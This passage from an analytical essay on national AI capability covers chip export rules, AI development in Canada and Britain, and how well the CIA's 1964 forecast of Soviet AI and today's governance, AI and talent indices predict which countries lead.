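Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting its order between sites. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exception.

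The rule is too new to have affected any published model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. That would return China to roughly where CAISI placed it in spring 2026. It would also suggest that much of China's recent success depended on foreign hardware, a weakness Yandex also had in 2021. If the gap stays near three months through 2027, better methods and Chinese chips are probably making up for the lost computing power.

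### Canada and the revival of neural networks

Canada gave good neural network researchers steady support when the subject was unfashionable, as Trapeznikov had done for learning theory researchers in Moscow. Geoffrey Hinton, a British scientist, moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want American military money. From 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, funded a small programme that brought Hinton together with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York, at a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

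In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their multilayer network, AlexNet, failed to include the right answer in its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so a small team could still reach the frontier of the field in Canada, which had no chip industry.

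The three founded a company, which Google bought at auction in 2013 for $44 million. Krizhevsky and Sutskever joined Google, and in 2015 Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. He was born in the Soviet Union and left as a child, so first that country and then Canada lost someone who became one of the most influential researchers in the field.

In 2017 the Canadian government announced what it called the world's first national AI strategy, with C$125 million for research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Bengio stayed in Canada and built one of the largest academic groups in the world. Canadian companies did less well. Element AI, a Montreal firm, had raised about $257 million, but the American company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for less than that. Cohere, in Toronto, builds its own language models for businesses. Investors valued it at about $7 billion in September 2025,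 a small fraction of what they thought OpenAI or Anthropic was worth. In 2024 the government promised C$2 billion for computing power.

People left because American companies offered more money and far more computers. Nothing in this record looks like the Soviet pattern, since no ministry blocked AlexNet and nobody kept students out of a university because of their nationality.

### DeepMind and British ownership

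Britain kept DeepMind's people after the company passed into American ownership. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders wanted to stay in London, and most of the work stayed there with them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google merged DeepMind with its main AI laboratory in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. The combined laboratory makes Gemini, one of the leading language models.

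Staying independent would have been expensive for DeepMind. It lost £477 million in 2019 alone, more than six times what Canada had budgeted for its whole first AI strategy, and Google wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. A British government or pension fund seems very unlikely to have covered such losses for a laboratory then best known for programs that played board games.

Foreign ownership has also had disadvantages. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more legal independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In January 2023, DeepMind closed its Edmonton office during Google's job cuts, although some of Canada's best researchers worked there. Executives in California could also close a team in London. Since January 2022, British ministers have been able to block AI takeovers on national security grounds, under a law that did not exist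 when Google bought DeepMind.

The British state does some things well that few others attempt. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release and has measured how far Chinese models lag on hacking tasks. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, became fully operational in July 2025. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 2,048 slower Nvidia chips, so Britain could train a respectable model with public money, but it would have to spend far more to keep up with the leaders year after year.

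### Does governance quality decide the outcome?

| | Russia | China | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Strong mathematics schools | The largest supply of top researchers | Pioneers of deep learning | DeepMind and strong universities |
| Computing power | Mostly Nvidia machines from before the war | Restricted Nvidia chips and weaker Chinese ones | Free to buy chips, late to invest | Google's machines, and a modest public supply |
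| Main firms | Yandex, Sber | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others | Cohere | Google DeepMind, under American ownership |
| Retention | About a tenth of programmers left in 2022 | Many stay or return, many settle in the United States | Professors often stay, founders and companies often leave | People mostly stay, ownership left |
| Standing in late 2026 | About 12 months behind the United States, by Sber's estimate | Best open models, roughly 3 to 8 months behind | Important research, no leading general model | Frontier work in London for an American owner |

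Russia supports the claim that bad governance destroys capability, because it lost chips, foreign investors and many of its best programmers when its leaders chose to invade Ukraine in 2022. But Yandex had grown into a good AI company over about two decades under much the same leaders, despite weak rules and political pressure. The damage therefore came more from one enormous mistake than from the everyday quality of government. Russia might also have lagged without the war. According to Chinese commentary on Huxiu and Phoenix, the market of about 200 million Russian speakers is too small to pay for frontier research.

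China's success shows that a country does not need political freedom to build excellent AI. It is weaker evidence against the claim that good governance matters, since a repressive government can still let companies compete, publish and import knowledge. The quality of Chinese models does not by itself show that Chinese governance is good, and the other evidence is mixed. The purchasing records show that local governments gave firms useful data, but in 2020 and 2021 the central government wrecked the plans of several large technology companies with sudden new rules. Treating people by known rules therefore seems less important for building frontier systems than competition and open exchange between engineers. It may matter more later, if founders begin to fear that success will attract the state's attention.

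Canada is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that governance decides the outcome. Its economy is about as large as Russia's, its institutions are far better by almost any standard, and it can buy as many chips as it can afford. Yet it has no domestic AI assistant comparable in popularity to Russia's Alice or GigaChat. Russians use their own products partly because sanctions removed the competition, while Canadians can use ChatGPT. Good governance also made it easier for Canadian talent and companies to leave, because people didn't need permission to take a job in California or sell a firm to Google.

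Whether Britain has succeeded depends on what one wants from AI. It has the skills, the salaries and much of the scientific credit, which is more than the Soviet Union kept from its work on learning machines. But it does not control what DeepMind builds or who may use it. More money and a larger home market would have helped both Canada and Britain more than better institutions. Only the United States and China now have enough skilled people, money and computing power to support several competing frontier laboratories.

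## Forecasting national capability, from the CIA's 1964 report to today's indices

It is easier to explain the Soviet failure afterwards than it would have been to predict it. One American forecast from the time is precise enough to check. In July 1964 the CIA completed a 67-page report on Soviet AI research, which drew mainly on Soviet publications available by that May. It made three predictions:

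- Soviet research, already about level with American work, would advance at least as fast as research in the West.
- Significant theoretical achievements within five years were "highly probable".
- Once researchers had turned their theories into designs, Soviet engineers would "probably" be able to produce the equipment.

### What the CIA looked at

The analysts gave most weight to official support, which they thought explained why Soviet research seemed to be advancing faster than Western research. They also took open debate as a sign of how much the leadership cared about AI. In June 1962, about 1,000 specialists had met in Moscow to discuss the philosophy of cybernetics. Glushkov argued there that a machine could become smarter than one person, or even a group, but not than human society.

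The other signs were the people and institutions involved. Eminent scientists such as Kolmogorov took part in the discussions, leading researchers taught seminars in Moscow and Kyiv, and an appendix listed dozens of institutes and laboratories. This activity was real, but seminars require little equipment or money.

The analysts judged Soviet work on self-organizing systems by comparing the papers from a 1961 symposium in Kyiv with those from a 1959 American conference. The topics and level were similar, so they estimated that the Soviet Union was two to three years behind the United States in 1961. Comparing papers is a sensible way to assess ideas, but it works poorly for machines.

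The report did describe some machines. Kovalevskii's reading machine in Kyiv had reportedly failed on only 2 of 35,000 typed numbers. In Moscow, Aizerman had tested the potential functions method on handwritten digits. After training on ten examples each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, his machine made no mistakes on 750 new ones. With all ten digits, its accuracy fell to 85 per cent.

An accuracy of 85 per cent per digit was impressive for so few examples, but no bank could have used the machine. If its mistakes were independent, it would have read a six-digit number correctly only about 38 per cent of the time. The analysts mentioned that an American device that used a very similar method to identify sonar contacts was just becoming operational, so the Americans were closer to putting the idea to practical use.

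### What the CIA left out

The CIA's 1964 report deliberately excluded the ordinary use of digital computers. Its analysts expected AI to need different hardware, probably analogue or partly analogue, because a digital computer performs one step at a time while the brain seems to do many things at once. Learning machines ended up running mostly on digital computers, so the analysts had left out the industry that would supply the hardware. The CIA later estimated that the United States built about 17 times as many computers as the Soviet Union between 1955 and 1969.

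The CIA's 1964 report also did not cover who outside research wanted these machines, or whether rival agencies would let anyone build them. It called Glushkov one of the most politically powerful people in Soviet cybernetics, but soon afterwards the leaders of the Council of Ministers rejected his design for a national network. The seminars were evidence of who was teaching in 1964, but not of whom the universities would admit in the 1970s.

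The CIA's list of researchers included Aizerman, Braverman, Bongard and Ivakhnenko, but not Lerner, Vapnik or Chervonenkis, although Vapnik and Lerner had published their first method in 1963. The CIA therefore predicted a theoretical advance without noticing the people who would make the most important one. The prediction was only partly luck, because a country with so many good groups was likely to produce something important, even if nobody could say which group would.

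### How good was the forecast?

| What the CIA wrote in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soviet AI research was about level with American | Roughly right for theory, wrong for computers |
| It would advance at least as fast as in the West | Right for the theory of learning in the 1960s, wrong for working systems |
| Significant theoretical achievements would come within five years | Right: Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and Ivakhnenko, published theirs in 1968 |
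| Engineers could produce the equipment | Right for a few prototypes, wrong for machines in regular use |
| Marxist doctrine was not holding the research back | Right |

Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade predictions. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

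The CIA gave no numbers, but if we take "highly probable" to mean 90 per cent and the other two predictions to mean 75 per cent, we can score them. The prediction about theory was right, so it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The other two score 0.06 each if they were right and 0.56 each if they were wrong. The average is about 0.05 if both are judged right and 0.38 if both are judged wrong, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by guessing 50 per cent every time.

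The range is so wide because the CIA never defined "equipment". A handmade robot in a Kyiv park would satisfy the wording, but an American official reading the report would want to know whether the Soviet Union could make such machines in large numbers, and the forecast was wrong about that.

### The CIA's review of 1965

Two years later, the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) found that Soviet progress was "accelerating". One of its main reasons was that the number of cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled in a year, with the addition of six new ones.

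Half of the new institutes added little to work on computers or learning machines, because those in Yerevan and Baku were reorganized computer centres and the one in Leningrad was for social research. By then almost any subject in the Soviet Union could be called cybernetics, so a count of institutes with that name partly measured how fashionable the name was.

The same review praised the new BESM-6 computer but warned that it would take some years to turn this advance into widely available machines and software. Most of the Americans who attended the Black Sea conference of September 1965 thought that Soviet work on controlling industry by computer was still at the planning stage, or that the computers only displayed data to human operators. These observations were more accurate than the count of institutes, but they did not change the overall verdict.

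The review also covered plans for a national computer network and identified 350 computer centres that might join it. Gerovitch points out in Baltic Worlds that such centres rarely had more than one machine and that no network connected them. An earlier CIA report had warned that regional connections would be in place by 1967.

### Alarm in the Kennedy administration

Some American officials had been worried about Soviet cybernetics since at least 1962. On 15 October that year, John Ford, who led the CIA's work on the subject, spoke about it at the home of the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to guests including the attorney general, Robert Kennedy. News that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk.

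The officials asked for more information even during the Cuban missile crisis. Ford sent Arthur Schlesinger a summary on 17 October, writing as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject. Three days later Schlesinger told Robert Kennedy that if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare the United States and the Soviet Union.

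The panel's experts were far less worried. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that Soviet mathematical planning did no more than American companies already did between them. The Soviet Union collected enormous amounts of economic data, he wrote, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. Herbert Simon, who also took part, later called the CIA's document "a fairy story". His judgment is more credible because he was a leading AI researcher and, as he recalled, a frightening report would have brought his field all the money it could use. However, he published it in 1991, when the outcome was already known.

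The panel never finished its study, because Kennedy died and Wiesner resigned. In 1964 Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see the results of cybernetics, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

Gerovitch thinks the CIA's analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for government policy. They had read many of the scientists' publications, and scientists seeking funding have good reason to sound confident. Wiesner learned more by looking for factories that used the technology, which required no special access.

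The CIA had predicted that Soviet research would keep up with the West, but the alarm may also have helped make that forecast wrong by encouraging American spending. From 1963 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded AI so generously that Marvin Minsky remembered having trouble spending the money. The official in charge, J. C. R. Licklider, was close to Wiesner. Gerovitch believes the scare drew American officials' attention to how people and computers work together, though ARPA had its own reasons for funding the research.

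### Governance scores

Analysts today have much more data. The best-known measure of how well states work is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe the current version, which covers more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. It uses 35 sources to give each country separate scores for six things:

- how far citizens can choose their government and hold it to account
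- political stability
- the effectiveness of government, including the civil service
- the quality of regulation for private business
- the rule of law
- control of corruption

The sources are surveys and expert assessments, so the scores measure what people think of a government. Kaufmann and Kraay's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* described the data in the previous version as "subjective perceptions". Perceptions can be better evidence than laws, because a country may have excellent laws that nobody enforces. But experts may assume that a rich country must be well run.

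Combining many sources does not remove an error that they share. Suppose a country's true score is 50, and three groups of experts all add 10 points because the country is rich. They also make small errors of their own, so they report 62, 58 and 60. The average is 60, because the small errors cancel out and the shared 10-point error remains.

Wealth may also improve governance directly, since a rich state can pay for good courts and civil servants. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which governance strongly predicts income, but the influence probably runs in both directions. If countries with high governance scores also build better AI, the reason may simply be that they are richer and can afford it.

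The World Bank's team found that the scores change little when it uses different sources or weights. This shows that the method is stable, but not that the scores predict anything about technology. The team recommends using the scores as a starting point, because they are too general to show the effect of a particular policy. None of the six scores directly measures whether two ministries can settle a dispute, and the failure to settle one did most to stop Glushkov's network. Canada scores well above China on measures of this kind, but China has much stronger AI models.

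### Stanford's ranking of AI countries

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries specifically on AI. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) reports that the first version combined 42 indicators in eight categories, including research, the economy, education, infrastructure and public opinion. The indicators included journal articles, private investment and the number of AI laws passed. A panel of experts decided how much each category should count.

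These weights can decide the ranking. Suppose country A scores 80 for research and 20 for infrastructure, while country B scores 40 and 50. A leads 62 to 43 if research counts for 70 per cent, but B leads 47 to 38 if infrastructure does. Country A resembles the Soviet Union in 1964, so a panel that admired theory and weighted research heavily would have ranked it too high.

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool includes investment and infrastructure, which the CIA's report on AI left out. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, updated it with data up to 2024. According to Aigazine, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59. Another update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but until then the figures are about two years old.

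China's score was less than half the American one, although its best models are only months behind. The score reflects the size and variety of a country's whole AI sector, not just its best model. India's third place likewise does not mean that Indian laboratories are about to catch up with Chinese ones. Stanford's researchers designed the tool to compare countries and track them over time. It does not include predictions of which country will have which capability by when, so nobody can grade it as a forecast.

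### Counting researchers

Talent trackers record where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, studied and where they work now. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the country of a researcher's first degree is a rough guide to where they come from. The original tracker used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference.

MacroPolo's 2023 update, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, found that the United States was the leading place for top AI researchers to work. China has since taken the lead. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, treats the contest between American and Chinese models as essentially a contest for talent. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie's main finding that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6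 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent.

*美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the new tracker covers 10,280 researchers. Nearly 60 per cent of them took their first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States. Of those with a Chinese degree, 69 per cent work in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022.

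If 60 per cent of the top researchers studied in China and 69 per cent of those work there, they make up about 41 per cent of the total and nearly all of those who work in China. The country therefore attracts almost no top researchers who studied elsewhere. In the United States, where 34 per cent of the total work but only 13 per cent studied, more than 60 per cent of the top researchers there must have taken their first degree abroad. American AI depends much more on immigration, so a change in visa policy could do it more harm.

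A study of an important company can test whether the general pattern holds there. Hoover Institution (2026) extended its earlier study of DeepSeek to 356 authors, including those who worked on the company's V4 model, and again found that most had made their careers in China. Those who had trained in the United States were about as likely to return to China however long they had stayed.

A talent tracker would have been misleading about the Soviet Union in 1964. It would have shown many excellent papers and almost perfect retention, but retention was high because the state did not let people leave. The share of researchers who stay is informative only if they are free to go. Trackers also miss people who publish nothing, which is a growing problem now that American companies keep many of their methods secret. Canada had some of the best researchers in the field and still has no leading general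 model, which shows the limits of talent as a predictor.

### Ding's argument about spreading technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks most of these measures track the wrong thing. Ding (2023) told a US government commission that analysts had overestimated Soviet technology after the war because they counted inventions and neglected how widely the economy used them. He calls strong innovation with weak adoption a "diffusion deficit" and expects a country with one to find it harder to sustain its rise.

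*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) applies this argument to China. Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) compares today's China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s. It quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that the technology in use in Soviet industry was, on average, behind that of the United States or Western Europe in every major branch. By looking at the technology in use, the CIA judged Soviet capability better than it had in its optimistic report on AI five years earlier.

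The argument fits the Soviet cases well. START built a parallel computer that a factory eventually wanted to make, but hardly anyone could use it. In his 2024 book, Ding tests the argument on three industrial revolutions, on Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1980s, and on statistics from many countries. He argues that the winner in each revolution was the country that trained enough ordinary engineers to use a new technology everywhere, even if others had invented more.

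*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that the book is useful only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which inventions will matter everywhere, and their effects may take decades to appear. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know, before the results are in, which institutions spread technology well. Otherwise an analyst could call a country's institutions good because its technology had spread.

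Ding concedes that he does not specify the institutions, since they have changed from evening lectures for mechanics to degrees in computer science, but he replies that they all give many people the skills to use the technology. That is a reasonable answer, and it gives a forecaster something to count, such as the number of trained engineers outside the leading laboratories.

David Kang doubts that Japan could ever have overtaken the United States, whatever its institutions, because its population was so much smaller. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of the American one in the early 1990s, while China's has so far reached only about 65 per cent. But if Kang is right, Canada's small population would help explain why it did not build a frontier model.

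Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, so it does not predict who will build the best AI model next year. Either China or the United States could lead in models and still use them less widely than the other. He concluded in the book that the United States was better placed than China to train people to use AI, but it is too early to tell whether he was right.

### Six questions for a forecaster

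The Soviet record suggests six questions that an analyst could ask about any country. For the Soviet Union, the questions have to be about computers in general, because hardly anyone anywhere used learning machines in 1964. The answers below are rough judgments, and those for later years use the same evidence as the histories of the individual countries.

| Question | USSR, 1964 | USSR, 1985 | Russia, 2021 | China, 2026 | Canada, 2026 | Britain, 2026 |
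|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do foreign researchers build on its work? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can its laboratories get enough modern computers? | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Do users outside research rely on its systems? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| If one agency or firm blocks a project, can it go to another? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
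| Can engineers find out how rival systems work? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Can able young people enter the field, and do they stay by choice? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A simple rule would be that a country will fail to build a lasting capability if the answer to any of the questions is "no". This rule gives the correct forecast for the Soviet Union in both years. In 1964 the CIA's analysts looked mainly at the first question and part of the last, the two on which the Soviet Union did best.

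The rule fails in other places. In 2021 none of Russia's answers to the six questions was "no", but within months it lost its chip supplies and many of its programmers because it invaded Ukraine. No one could have predicted this from the six questions. Russia's answer to the question about computers has since become "no", but tens of millions of people still use its AI products. Either the rule is wrong or the damage takes longer to show.

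The questions also do not distinguish China from Canada and Britain, because the answers for all three are similar. They help to predict whether a country will have working systems, but not whether it will reach the frontier, which also takes a great deal of money. A large home market helps too. They do not cover ownership, so Britain does well even though an American company controls its best laboratory. The Soviet Union would have failed the test while it was building the world's first satellite, which it could do because building a few rockets does not depend on satisfying thousands of customers.

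### Too few cases

The two Soviet columns are not a real test of the questions, because the questions come from the Soviet failure. Hindsight affects the answers less. Wiesner's tour, Arrow's letter and the American visitors' impressions all date from 1962 to 1965, so an analyst could have answered most of the questions at the time.

Adding questions to the rule until it fits every known case is the mistake that Vapnik and Chervonenkis warned their colleagues about, even though a question about money would account for Canada and one about the risk of war would account for Russia.

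Their formula gives the number of known cases an analyst needs. An analyst who can keep or drop each of the six questions has 2⁶ = 64 possible lists. To be 95 per cent sure that a list which fits all the known cases will be wrong about no more than a tenth of new ones, the analyst needs (ln 64 − ln 0.05) / 0.1 cases, or 72. The table has six, and two of them are the same country. With eight questions there would be 256 possible lists, and the analyst would need 86 cases.

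Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that one of the lists is correct and that the cases come independently from a source that does not change. But countries copy each other's policies and buy each other's chips, and the technology changes every few years. Two graphics cards were enough to reach the frontier in 2012, so a list that worked then would have put far too little weight on computing power ten years later.
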